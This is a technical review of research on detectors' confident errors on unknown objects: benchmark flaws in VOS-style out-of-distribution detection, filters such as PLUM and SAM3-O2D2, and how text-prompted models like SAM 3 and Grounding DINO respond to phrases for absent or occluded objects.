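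In principle, a detector can handle an unknown object correctly by treating it as background. During training, any region without a labelled object counts as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that the detector therefore learns not to detect the unlabelled objects in those regions. Street-scene training data contains thousands of unlabelled bins and lamp posts, but probably no elephants. Without such examples, training does not fix the detector's score for an elephant, which then depends on how closely the animal's features resemble those of a known class.

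Ilyas and colleagues report results for an ordinary detector trained only on the known classes of a driving dataset. On RoadAnomaly, a set of web photographs of unusual things on roads, it drew well-placed boxes around 445 of 731 unknown objects (61%) and labelled each as a known class. On two sets of road obstacles, it did so for only 25% and 29%. The obstacles in at least one of these sets are small, so size may explain part of the difference.

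If the trouble is a lack of background examples, adding some should help. He and colleagues asked a language model for categories that resemble the known classes, checked its suggestions by hand, and collected about 2,000 photographs of them. They then trained YOLOv10 for 20 more rounds with these lookalikes as background. They also tried a filter that compares each box's features with those of its nearest known examples. The table gives the number of false detections:

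| Known classes | Test images | Original | Original with filter | Retrained | Retrained with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Similar | 708 | 297 | 145 | 78 |
| BDD100K | Less similar | 641 | 290 | 136 | 83 |
| VOC | Similar | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |
| VOC | Less similar | 431 | 176 | 140 | 87 |

Retraining removed more errors than the filter in every row of the table. It also helped with the less similar images, although the added photographs were all lookalikes. On driving scenes, it lowered mAP on the known classes by about one point. The reduction in errors may be slightly overstated, because He and colleagues tracked the false detections during training and chose a version that balanced them against mAP. The filter's threshold also rejects about 5% of the detections on images of known objects, which the table doesn't show.

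### The VOS benchmark and its two measures

Much of the research since 2022 has focused on filters like this one, which leave the detector's boxes unchanged and predict whether each covers a known object. Du and colleagues introduced the standard benchmark for these filters along with their own method, VOS. The benchmark takes its known classes from VOC or BDD100K and its unknown objects from subsets of COCO and OpenImages that are supposed to contain no known class. Every detection on a VOC or BDD100K image counts as known, and every detection on a COCO or OpenImages image counts as unknown, whatever the box covers.

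The benchmark reports two numbers. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen known detection gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Suppose three known detections score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The known detection scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50%.

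The other number, FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% acceptance), is the share of unknown detections accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. One comparison had 17,155 known detections and 1,216 unknown ones. An FPR95 of 44% there means that a filter accepting about 16,300 of the known detections also accepts about 535 unknown objects labeled as known classes.

A detector's own class score is a poor filter for objects outside its classes. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) found that filtering by this score gave Faster R-CNN an FPR95 between 72% and 81%, depending on the pair of datasets. A threshold that removed 5% of the known detections would therefore remove only 19% to 28% of the unknown ones.

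### Known objects in the unknown images

Some of the benchmark's "unknown" images contain known objects. He et al. searched the OpenImages subset with a detector trained on more than 500 classes and found 220 known objects in 104 of its 1,852 images. Those images are only 5.6% of the subset, but the known objects made up about 13% of everything the tested detectors reported. The benchmark counts a correct "car" box in one of these images as an error that the filter should have caught. Removing the 104 images lowered FPR95 by 9.9 points for the VOC detector and 5.6 points for the driving detector.

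Montoya and colleagues inspected the images by hand and found even more overlap. They counted 106 images with people or parts of people and 142 with a dining table, which is a VOC class. The dining-table images are often labelled only for the food and cutlery, so an automatic search of the labels would miss the table.

The reverse problem, unknown objects in test images meant to contain only known ones, loosens the threshold. He et al. estimate that 8.7% of the VOC test images and 16.5% of the BDD100K images contain at least one unknown object. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections on such a test set, and 30 of them are camels and penguins that it has labelled as known classes. A good filter rejects all 30, but the benchmark counts each as a wrongly rejected known object. If the filter may reject only 50 detections in total, 20 rejections remain for everything else, so the threshold has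 to be looser than it should be and more unknown objects pass.

He and colleagues also recommend reporting results without "outliers" among the known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. Removing them lowered the FPR95 of their nearest-neighbour filter from 54% to 45%. Unlike correcting mistakes in the labels, this makes the task easier, because an odd-looking bird is still a bird and a filter in use would have to deal with it.

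### Photographs from different collections

Because the known and unknown images come from different collections, a filter can score well by responding to the style of a photograph. Lee and colleagues tested for this by placing an empty box in each image, away from any detection. A filter that responds only to objects should give these boxes similar scores in both collections, so its AUROC on them should be near 50.

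*SAFE* (2022) trains a small network on features from selected layers of the detector. On boxes with no object in them, its AUROC differed from the chance level of 50 by as much as 44 points, so its scores separated the two collections almost completely. Lee and colleagues then replaced the known VOC objects with objects of the same classes from COCO, the source of the unknown objects. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, which leaves it close to chance, since its benchmark figure for this pair was 78.6.

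Whether a box touches the edge of the image can also help distinguish known from unknown detections. With another detector, 2.7% of the known BDD100K detections touched the edge, compared with 32% to 34% of the unknown ones. A rule based only on this difference would have had an AUROC of about 65.

Lee and colleagues also cite Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2025), who found that VOS's advantage largely disappears when known and unknown objects both come from COCO. The reason isn't clear. Sensitivity to photographic style, which affects SAFE, doesn't seem to explain it, because swapping the source of the known objects changed VOS's AUROC by only 0.1 points in Lee and colleagues' own check.

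### Unknown objects that get no box

AUROC and FPR95 are calculated only from the boxes that a detector reports. According to Montoya and colleagues, Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes reported no boxes in 59% of the benchmark's OpenImages images and 45% of its COCO images. If a detector ignored every unknown object, neither measure could be calculated.

They rebuilt the benchmark by removing the overlapping images, adding new ones and sorting the result by similarity to the known classes. For VOC, the "near" set includes zebras (close to horses), foxes (dogs) and laptops (televisions), while the "far" set holds everything else. A "farther" set uses the driving classes. The rebuilt benchmark has 7,767 images, and its added measures use the labelled boxes of the unknown objects. One of these is the share of unknown objects that end up with a known label:

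normalised open-set error = unknown objects reported as a known class / all labelled unknown objects.

This share was highest for near objects and fell steadily with distance. Near objects were also the easiest to find. On average, the detectors and filters together boxed about 14% of near objects and correctly marked them as unknown, compared with 3% to 9% of the farther ones. A zebra looks enough like a horse to get a box, and the same resemblance makes "horse" a likely label. Scores on the older measures barely differed between near and far objects.

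The best filter also depended on the known classes. For Faster R-CNN, a score computed from the logits had an AUROC of 86.5 on near COCO objects but only 72.4 on the farther ones. A score based on an intermediate layer did better on the farther objects, with an AUROC of 96.6 compared with 73.8 on the near ones. A filter chosen for everyday photographs could therefore work poorly in a car.

### PLUM

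Such scores are hard to compare partly because they change with the size of the box. Lee and colleagues' own filter, PLUM (November 2026), addresses this problem. In an artificial example, they gave small known boxes an average distance of 10 from the typical known object and large ones an average of 0, and placed unknown objects 2 units farther out at each size. A single threshold that kept 95% of all known boxes rejected 10% of the small ones and missed every unknown object among the large ones, and the AUROC was 71. Comparing each box only with others of its size raised the AUROC to 92 without changing any of the distances.

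PLUM needs no extra training and works on a finished detector. It handles each detection as follows:

1. It takes the features inside the box from the last stage of the detector's general image network, before the layers that exist only to find the known classes. It averages them over a 7-by-7 grid and scales the result to length 1. For the network tested, this gives a list *z* of 2,048 numbers.
2. It measures how far *z* lies from the average feature list μ_c of each known class and keeps the smallest distance: min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c). Here Σ describes how known objects vary around their class averages. A deviation counts for more in a direction where known objects vary little.
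3. It assigns the box to one of eight groups, according to four size levels and whether the box touches the edge of the image. A fitted line removes any remaining trend with size inside the group.
4. It ranks the box among *n* reference boxes from the same group, which come from the detector's training images: u = (1 + number of reference boxes at least as far away) / (n + 1).
5. It marks the object as unknown if *u* is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

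In one example, Faster R-CNN detected a giraffe as a horse with a score of 0.96. The giraffe's PLUM rank was 0.002, while a real horse's was 0.92. The rank describes how unusual a box would be if it showed a known object, not the probability that the animal is a horse. With 999 reference boxes, a rank of 0.002 would mean that only one of them lay as far from the known classes as the giraffe.

The table compares PLUM with other methods on Faster R-CNN. Each cell gives AUROC (higher is better) and then FPR95 (lower is better), in per cent.

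| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's class score | 83.2 / 72.0 | 81.4 / 74.6 | 75.9 / 80.8 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| VOS | 89.6 / 46.4 | 85.7 / 54.4 | 86.5 / 45.9 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
| SAFE | 78.6 / 51.1 | 90.7 / 24.0 | 92.0 / 23.9 | 95.3 / 14.0 |
| PLUM | 91.5 / 44.2 | 94.5 / 29.3 | 95.1 / 24.4 | 97.5 / 13.9 |

PLUM has the best AUROC in all four columns, but SAFE has a lower FPR95 in two of them. SAFE's figures are doubtful, given its scores on empty boxes. PLUM's AUROC of 94.5 for VOC against OpenImages is also doubtful. PLUM scored 73.5 there on empty boxes, so some of the 94.5 probably comes from the photographs and not the objects. In the other three columns, its AUROC on empty boxes was within 6 points of 50, which is chance level.

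Both the grouping and the choice of layer mattered. On VOC, the distance in step 2 had an average AUROC of 74.2 when all boxes were ranked together and 93.0 with the full procedure. The same procedure applied to a late layer of the classifier reached only 65.0. Lee and colleagues argue that layers built only for the known classes need not preserve the features that distinguish an unknown object.

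PLUM bounds the rate of false alarms. At a level of 0.05, it should reject at most 5% of the known objects in each group. The proof assumes that new known boxes and reference boxes are exchangeable, meaning that a new box is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the lowest 5% is then at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the distances.

The assumption doesn't hold exactly, because the detector has already learned from the images that supply the reference boxes. Boxes from one image also tend to resemble each other. The rejection rate on new images ranged from 0.8% to 7.5% across the VOC groups and from 2.6% to 5.8% across the driving groups. With a single threshold for all boxes, it reached 20% and 37%. But these new images came from the same collections as the training images. Fog or a different camera could move known objects away from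 their class averages and push the rate well above 5%.

The bound also doesn't limit how many unknown objects are accepted. For VOC against COCO, 44% were, and Lee and colleagues show a zebra accepted as a horse. Nor does the bound guarantee that most rejected objects are unknown. When unknown objects are rare, most rejections can be of known objects, just as most gun alerts can be false when guns are rare. If one detection in 1,000 were an unknown object, and PLUM rejected 56% of those and 5% of the known objects, only about 1% of its rejections would be unknown objects.

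### Training on artificial unknown objects

VOS changes the detector's training instead of adding a filter afterwards. As Ilyas and colleagues describe, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class, draws artificial examples from the low-probability edges, and trains the classifier to treat them as unknown. These examples have no corresponding images. They affect how the detector classifies a box it has already proposed, but not whether it proposes one.

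Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for things that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to paint them into pictures, either onto roads or over existing objects. They then checked the results with a text-prompted detector, because the generator's output did not always match the request. In 1,307 cases it had replaced a car with another car. Training on these images would have taught the new detector that some cars are unknown objects. The final training set had 15,604 artificial objects, all labelled with one extra class for unknown things.

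They compared a detector trained this way with one trained on known classes only and with a retrained VOS. On RoadObstacle, which has 557 obstacles, the results were:

| Training | Obstacles found | False alarms | AP on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 142 | 144 | 42.2 |
| VOS | 16 | 17 | 42.0 |
| Painted objects | 474 | 471 | 40.6 |

The detector trained only on known classes was credited with finding an obstacle if it drew a box around it, whatever the label. Painting objects into the training images raised the share of obstacles found from 25% to 85% and lowered AP on the known classes by 1.6 points. Half of the resulting detector's reports were still false alarms, and on RoadAnomaly about three-quarters were. The comparison puts VOS at a disadvantage because VOS was designed to separate known detections from unknown ones rather than to find more objects.

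The improvement didn't depend much on painting the same kinds of object that appeared in the test images. Of the 90 kinds painted, 20 also appeared there. For one detector, removing those 20 lowered AP by at most 1.5 points, and removing 20 that didn't appear lowered it by less than 1 point. For a second detector, the losses were larger on one test set, but about the same whichever 20 kinds were removed.

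### A second model as a check

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses the text-prompted model SAM 3 to check a detector's labels. If the detector labels an elephant "cow", the method prompts SAM 3 to find every cow in the image. It accepts the detection if SAM 3 returns a cow with a high enough score whose box has an IoU of at least 0.2 with the detector's box. Otherwise it marks the object as unknown. SAM 3 runs once for each class detected in an image, and many images need only one run or none.

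On the full driving benchmark, the method had an FPR95 of 5.3% with COCO and 3.3% with OpenImages. PLUM's figures for the same type of detector, Deformable DETR, were 37.3% and 19.3%. But PLUM adds little computation, and running SAM 3 takes about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* introduced an earlier method, RONIN, which has an image generator redraw the object as the class the detector named and then compares the two versions. RONIN takes at least 0.48 seconds. Its FPR95 for driving scenes against COCO was 26% on the small subset of images in its evaluation but 58% on the full set, so results on small subsets need some caution.

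Görnhardt and colleagues also broke down the errors for VOC against COCO. At 95% acceptance, the method by definition rejects 5.00% of the detections on known images. Real known objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm accounted for only 0.27 percentage points of this. The other 4.73 points were the detector's own mistakes, such as a wrong class or an empty box. The benchmark counts all these rejections as errors because it treats every detection on a known image as a known object, but about 95% of them were correct. The same check could also catch confident errors that don't involve unknown objects.

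The method accepted 6.56% of the detections on unknown images. Some were real failures, such as a pineapple that the detector labelled "potted plant" and SAM 3 accepted. Others were detections of known objects that shouldn't have been in the test, such as a bottle in an OpenImages photograph.

A more realistic test used COCO photographs containing both known and unknown objects, which also removed the difference between collections. FPR95 rose to 16.2%, compared with 51.2% for RONIN. Görnhardt and colleagues ignored boxes that matched no labelled object, so the 16.2% doesn't include false alarms on background. In the original VOC and COCO test, FPR95 was higher for small objects (21.7%) than for large ones (3.7%).

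### The scope of "unknown"

These results depend on what counts as an unknown object, which is unclear until someone states which classes are known and how broadly to read their names. Montoya and colleagues list spoons and forks both as overlapping with "dining table" and as merely resembling it. They sorted the images by hand, so a fork on a visible table could go in the first group and a fork in close-up in the second, but another team could easily sort them differently. They also treat a photograph of a hand as containing a person. Görnhardt and colleagues describe a "chair" that SAM 3 did not confirm because it looked more like an armchair, and the benchmark counts it as a known object.

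Measuring how many unknown objects a detector finds is harder still, because it requires a list of everything that counts as an object. In a photograph of a zebra beside a fence, a bucket and a water trough, a detector that marks only the zebra as unknown has found all the unknown objects if only the zebra is labelled, but a quarter of them if all four are. If it also marks the bucket, that counts as a correct detection when all four are labelled and as a false alarm when only the zebra is. Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that their added measures need complete labels, so they keep AUROC and FPR95 alongside them.

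The objection is much weaker against the simple count of unknown objects reported as known ones, because that count requires clear definitions of only the known classes. A giraffe isn't a horse under any reasonable definition. A detector's intended use can also determine in advance which objects to include. For example, "anything on the road that could damage a car" excludes the fence and the trough without a list of every possible object.

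Whether an object is unknown also depends on the model. Elephants are unknown to a detector trained on VOC, but SAM 3 has very probably learned what they look like, which may be why it doesn't confirm an elephant as a cow. SAM3-O2D2's good results therefore show that a broadly trained model can correct a narrowly trained one, but they are weaker evidence about objects that are new to both. The same test would be hard to set up for SAM 3, because it accepts any phrase and so has no fixed list of known classes.

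## Text-prompted models asked for things that are not there

A text-prompted model marks the objects in an image that match a phrase the user types, so a test for confident errors is to ask for something that isn't in the image. If the prompt is "zebra" and the photograph shows only a horse, the model should return nothing, and any box or mask scoring above the operating threshold is an error.

### Scoring a region against a phrase

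Text-prompted detectors usually convert the phrase into a list of numbers and each candidate region into another list of the same length. The region's score depends on how similar the two lists are. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, write this as the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ × ‖t‖),

where v describes the region and t the phrase. In practice, each detector passes the comparison through a learned layer and a sigmoid. The approach comes from models such as CLIP, which learned to match whole images with captions.

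The score therefore measures resemblance. A horse has most of the features of a zebra, so its region will probably score fairly high for the phrase "zebra". A detector with fixed classes that include "horse" could choose that label instead, but a detector prompted only with "zebra" has no other label to choose. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector Grounding DINO did much better when given many phrases at once instead of one at a time, which fits this explanation.

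### SAM 3's presence score

SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object. Like DETR, it makes a fixed number of predictions per image, 200 by default. It splits the score of each prediction into two factors:

score = P(the concept is in the image) × P(this region matches, given that the concept is in the image).

SAM 3 computes the first factor, the presence score, once per image and applies it to all 200 predictions. In the horse photograph, the horse might get a region score of 0.90 for "zebra". If the presence score for "zebra" is 0.10, the final score is 0.09, far below SAM 3's usual threshold of 0.5. With the same region score for "horse" and a presence score of 0.98, the final score would be 0.88.

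Carion and colleagues separated the factors because recognising a concept often requires context from the whole image, while placing a mask depends on local detail. They trained the presence score on every image but the region scores only on images that contain the concept. Region scores therefore do little to prevent false detections when the concept is absent. If the presence score for "zebra" were wrongly 0.95, the horse would be detected as a zebra with a score of 0.86. DETR-type detectors are normally also trained to give low region scores when the concept is absent, but doing so here gave slightly worse results.

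They evaluated these choices with two measures, counting only predictions that score above 0.5. The presence correlation compares the model's yes-or-no answer with the truth for each pair of image and phrase. It is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. The mask score covers only images that contain the concept and combines missed objects, false masks and poor outlines. Multiplying the two gives a combined score. The three experiments used different training runs, so only rows from the same experiment are comparable:

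| Experiment | Version | Presence correlation | Mask score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence score | Without | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| | With | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |
| Hard negatives per image | 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| | 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| | 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
| AI verifiers | SAM 3 alone | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.0 |
| | Verifier supplies the presence score | 0.86 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
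| | Verifier also removes bad masks | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| | Human annotators | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |

The presence score improved the yes-or-no answers but lowered the mask score by two points. One likely reason is that multiplying by a number below 1 pushes the confidence of some correct masks under 0.5.

Hard negatives made a much larger difference. These are phrases for things absent from the image that an earlier version of SAM 3 had falsely detected. To find them, Carion and colleagues started from a phrase that did apply, such as "gray Siamese cat", and looked up related concepts, such as "tabby cat" and "Chihuahua", in a large catalogue. A language model suggested others. They kept a phrase only if SAM 3 produced a mask for it that overlapped the original object. Training with five hard negatives per image gave most of the benefit.

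Carion and colleagues made the AI verifiers by training Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to check annotations. One verifier checks whether a set of masks leaves out any object that matches the phrase. If it is given an image with no masks, an output of "nothing is missing" implies that the concept is absent. One minus the probability of that output can therefore replace SAM 3's presence score, and doing so closed more than a third of the gap to human annotators.

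Carion and colleagues argue that counting only predictions above 0.5 enforces good calibration, but changing every score above 0.5 to 0.99 would leave all the figures in the table the same. The experiments show that SAM 3 gives fewer wrong answers at one threshold, but not that predictions with a presence score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

### Edited images and misleading phrases

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, built a test called CAFE from images that suggest something false. They took labelled photographs from COCO and two other collections and had one AI model write editing instructions and another carry them out. Human reviewers discarded most of the 48,423 results, and an image stayed in only if at least two of three final reviewers judged the edit reliable and the phrases valid. The remaining 2,146 images each have one valid and one misleading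 phrase:

| Edit | Images | Example | Valid phrase | Misleading phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1,111 | A suitcase with a giraffe's markings | suitcase | giraffe |
| Background | 593 | A teddy bear in a snowy scene | teddy bear | polar bear |
| Material | 442 | An aeroplane turned into a cloud of the same shape | cloud | real airplane |

The next table shows the percentage of cases in which each system accepted the misleading phrase. Liang and colleagues used SAM 3's standard threshold and chose the thresholds that gave the other models their best results on a separate collection.

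| System | Threshold | Surface | Background | Material | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | 0.15 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 14.9 |
| SAM 3 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 0.2 | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 |
| YOLO-World | 0.15 | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 0.2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 |
| SAM 3 checked by GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 13.5 |

Grounded SAM 2, which gets its boxes from Grounding DINO, accepted almost everything. Its threshold of 0.2 is low, but Liang and colleagues chose it because it gave the best accuracy on ordinary photographs. OpenSeeD accepted fewer misleading phrases than SAM 3, but that may be simply because it finds less. Its mask score on valid phrases was only 41.3, compared with 65.4 for SAM 3.

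SAM 3's false masks were nearly always on the edited object. Masks that overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.3 accounted for 20.5 of the 21.2 percentage points, and raising the threshold to 0.7 made little difference. SAM 3 outlined the suitcase well but matched it to the wrong name.

Liang and colleagues designed every image to mislead, so these rates don't show how often SAM 3 accepts absent phrases in ordinary use. They did not select images by any model's errors, so the comparison between models is fairer than it would be on photographs that a particular detector got wrong. The rates also count every score above the threshold, which is 0.5 for SAM 3, even if the score is only just above it.

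### The check by a language model

In the last row of the table, GPT-5.5 decides whether to accept SAM 3's masks. It has up to ten steps, in which it can prompt SAM 3 with different phrases and zoom in on the results. It must run SAM 3 at least once and inspect a mask closely before accepting it. In one hospital scene, SAM 3 identified an ordinary desktop computer as an "ECG monitor". GPT-5.5 saw no heart trace on the screen, got no mask when it tried "patient monitor", and reported that the object was absent.

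The check lowered the overall false acceptance rate from 21.2% to 13.5%, but raised the rate for background edits from 7.9% to 12.0%. False acceptances rose by about 24 images for background edits (from about 47 to 71) and fell by about 24 for surface edits (from about 114 to 90), so the net reduction came entirely from material edits.

The instructions to GPT-5.5 may explain both results. They tell it to accept a related object when the request is slightly inaccurate, which could lead it to accept a skateboarder in the snow as a "snowboarder". They also warn that surfaces, backgrounds and materials may have changed, so that, for example, a marble statue of a person counts as a sculpture and not a person. SAM 3 had no such guidance, so part of the improvement on material edits may come from telling GPT-5.5 how the test defines its terms.

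Besides rejecting misleading phrases, the check raised the mask score on valid phrases from 65.4 to 75.1, probably because GPT-5.5 could try other wordings when the original phrase produced no results.

### A statue of a dog

People often call a statue of a dog a dog, so some of SAM 3's errors on material edits may only reflect a different naming convention. Material edits make up a fifth of CAFE's images but almost two-thirds of SAM 3's false acceptances. Without them, the model's false acceptance rate would be about 9.5% instead of 21.2%.

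Liang and colleagues anticipated the objection, noting that one of their source collections can label the same object as a toy, a deer and a toy deer. When an edit changed an object's material, they therefore used phrases such as "real airplane", "living dove" and "functional bicycle", which do not apply to a likeness. They also rejected edits that left the original name valid, such as changing a toilet's material to marble.

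This answers the objection as far as the labels go, because a crystal dove is not a living dove. But SAM 3 may have recognised the crystal and given too little weight to the word "living". In most photographs, "living dove" and "dove" refer to the same birds, so training on them would do little to teach a model the difference. Comparing SAM 3's scores for "dove", "living dove" and "crystal dove" on the same edited images would help show whether it failed to recognise the material or failed to use the adjective.

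In 37.8% of the material edits, SAM 3 found the edited object when given the misleading phrase but not when given the valid one. This suggests that naming conventions aren't the whole explanation, because a model that applied both names to the object should have found it with either phrase.

Naming also affects SAM 3's results on unedited photographs. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that when SAM 3 made errors on standard collections, it usually outlined a whole object well but gave it the wrong name. On ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, keeping SAM 3's masks but correcting their names raised the average IoU across classes by 47.2 points. Supplying perfect outlines but leaving the naming to SAM 3 lowered that average.

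In one of their examples, SAM 3 outlined a cushion almost perfectly but called it a "pillow". Many people would accept that name, but it counts as an error because the collection treats cushions and pillows as separate classes. The 47.2 points therefore include naming differences as well as recognition failures.

Trained annotators also sometimes disagree about whether a phrase such as "Jeep" applies at all. Carion and colleagues had three people independently annotate part of their test. The presence correlation was 0.87 between two randomly chosen annotations and 0.99 between the two that agreed best for each image. A test with only one annotation per phrase would count some of these disagreements as model errors.

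### Objects that the presence score rejects

A presence score can also be too low. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, ran SAM 3 on images that all contained the prompted concept. In a collection of glass-object photographs, it accepted the prompt "glass" for 93% of them but "see-through object" for only 1%. Both phrases applied to the same photographs, so a reliable presence probability should have been high for both.

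SAM 3 could still match the phrase "see-through object" to the right pixels. It has a second output that labels pixels instead of separate objects, and Wu and colleagues read this output before the presence score affected it. Its masks were nearly as accurate for "see-through object" (IoU 0.840) as for "glass" (0.878). With the phrase "camouflaged object", SAM 3 accepted only 2% of images of hidden animals. Setting the presence score to 1 and changing nothing else raised the IoU of its object masks from 0.010 to 0.469.

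This wording effect could explain some of the misses on valid phrases in CAFE. SAM 3 may fail to find a dove-shaped "amethyst crystal" because the phrase is unusual rather than because it mistakes the crystal for a bird.

Setting the presence score to 1 is reasonable when the user knows that the object is there. Carion and colleagues do this for counting. On one counting test, an early version of SAM 3 was right 94.0% of the time without the presence score and 89.3% with it. But fixing the score at 1 removes the model's main signal that something is absent. Wu and colleagues instead trained a separate presence estimate on images that people had verified did not contain the concept.

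### Size and wording

Soon and Hsieh measured how scores vary with object size and prompt wording. They tested three text-prompted detectors on 640 image-category pairs from COCO, and every prompt asked for something that was in the image. Grounding DINO's average score was 0.18 for small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels in area), 0.32 for medium ones and 0.52 for large ones (96 by 96 or more). YOLO-World's average rose from 0.15 for small objects to 0.62 for large ones.

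To test wording, they kept the image and box the same and made the phrase more general, for example from "a dog" to "a pet", "an animal" and "an object". All four phrases are true of a dog, but Grounding DINO's average score for large objects fell from 0.40 with the most specific phrase to 0.19 with the most general. A further experiment combined both factors:

| | Specific phrase | General phrase |
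|---|---|---|
| Large objects | 0.409 | 0.187 |
| Small objects | 0.171 | 0.071 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the model would detect a typical large dog when prompted with "a dog" but miss it when prompted with "an object". A fixed threshold therefore affects each phrase differently, even when every phrase describes the object correctly.

Soon and Hsieh attribute the size effect to averaging. If a detector averages noisy features over a region, a region with fewer pixels gives a less reliable direction for the list v. The noise usually turns v away from the phrase, which lowers the cosine. They derive

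average score ≈ cos θ × (1 − κ / 2a),

where θ is the angle without noise, a is the region's area in pixels and κ depends on the amount of noise.

This formula doesn't fit their own averages well. If small objects typically cover 20 by 20 pixels and medium ones 64 by 64, and the large-object average of 0.52 is the score without noise, then a κ that gives 0.18 for small objects predicts about 0.49 for medium ones. The measured average for medium objects was 0.32. The formula may fail for small objects because it assumes little noise, or something other than averaging may contribute.

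Detectors make more mistakes on small objects, with an AP of 0.43 against 0.70 for large ones, so lower scores for small objects show a bias only if they are lower than the accuracy justifies. Soon and Hsieh found that scores were too low in every size group, by 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. These figures probably give every score bin equal weight. They can't be averages over all detections, because the ordinary calibration error, which counts each detection equally, was only 0.102 for small objects and 0.110 for large ones. By that measure, small objects were no worse calibrated than large ones.

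Even so, these results point to underconfidence, whereas the calibration errors that Kuzucu and colleagues reported for Grounding DINO on COCO did not show whether the detector was over- or underconfident. These results come from prompts for objects that were present. The same detector can be underconfident about a dog when prompted for "a dog" and still make confident errors when prompted for a wolf that is not in the image.

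Soon and Hsieh also raised the scores of small and medium boxes with a formula that needs no labels. In images with both small and large objects, the ten highest-scoring detections then included 41.5% of the small objects present, up from 34.7%. But AP for the combined list fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because the change also moved false alarms up the list.

### The category and the particular object

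A robot that has to pick up a particular can must determine whether that can is in view. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested whether detector scores show this. Each simulated scene had 3 to 12 other food items between the camera and the target. The simulator supplied the exact number of target pixels in view, and the target counted as visible if there were at least 40.

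| Items in front | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the target visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Grounding DINO's average score | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Scenes with a score above 0.35 | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

Grounding DINO's score hardly changed as the target disappeared behind other items. With 12 items in front of the target, none of the model's confident boxes was on it. A robot that moved its camera only when the score was low would rarely move it, although every scene had a better viewpoint.

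Whether these boxes are errors depends on the request. He describes the objects in front as belonging to the target's category. If the prompt is "soup can" and another soup can is in view, a box around it is correct. The mistake is to treat the score as evidence about one particular can, because the phrase doesn't specify which can is meant.

OWLv2 and SAM 3 responded more to the target's disappearance. As the number of items rose from 3 to 12, OWLv2's average score fell from 0.12 to 0.04, and SAM 3's presence score fell from 0.25 to 0.05. He also reports that SAM 3 "found" the target in every heavily blocked scene when the threshold was set to keep at least 95% of visible targets. That threshold was 0.05, which was the lowest score in the data and the score of 221 of the 300 scenes. At its usual threshold of 0.5, SAM 3 would have rejected most of these scenes, including many with a visible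 target.

He repeated the test on 2,898 frames of real video. Grounding DINO's average score was 0.73 when the tracked object was fully visible and 0.53 when its visible area was less than 30% of its usual size. The detector still drew a box for the object in 99% of the 138 frames below 30%, and 94% of those boxes missed it.

He attributes the misses to other objects of the same category, but that can't explain the misses in 99 of the 138 frames, which came from clips with only one such object. Some of these may be false detections elsewhere in the image. Others may be boxes around the object's full extent, which would overlap too little with the small part still in view to count as correct.

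### Searching for absent objects

A home robot that searches its stored images for an object that isn't in them has many chances to detect it by mistake. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tested object searches in recordings of eight apartments, with 100 requests for each. About 30% of the requests named an absent object.

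Their system first retrieves the five stored images that best match the request, using either the images themselves or captions written by a language model. A second step then chooses one image or reports that the object is absent. The table compares several versions of the second step with captions for retrieval, and a search that runs SAM 3 on every image:

| Method | Absent objects correctly rejected | Present objects found |
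|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the captions | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM 3 checks the five images | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Language model sees captions and SAM 3's scores | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| SAM 3 checks every image | 67.6% | 72.5% |

Adding the visual check cut the share of absent objects that the system reported finding from more than nine in ten to fewer than one in ten. The rate without the check was unusually high. Paul and colleagues let the language model infer that an object, such as dish soap beside a kitchen sink, was probably there, which helps it find objects that are present but encourages guesses about absent ones.

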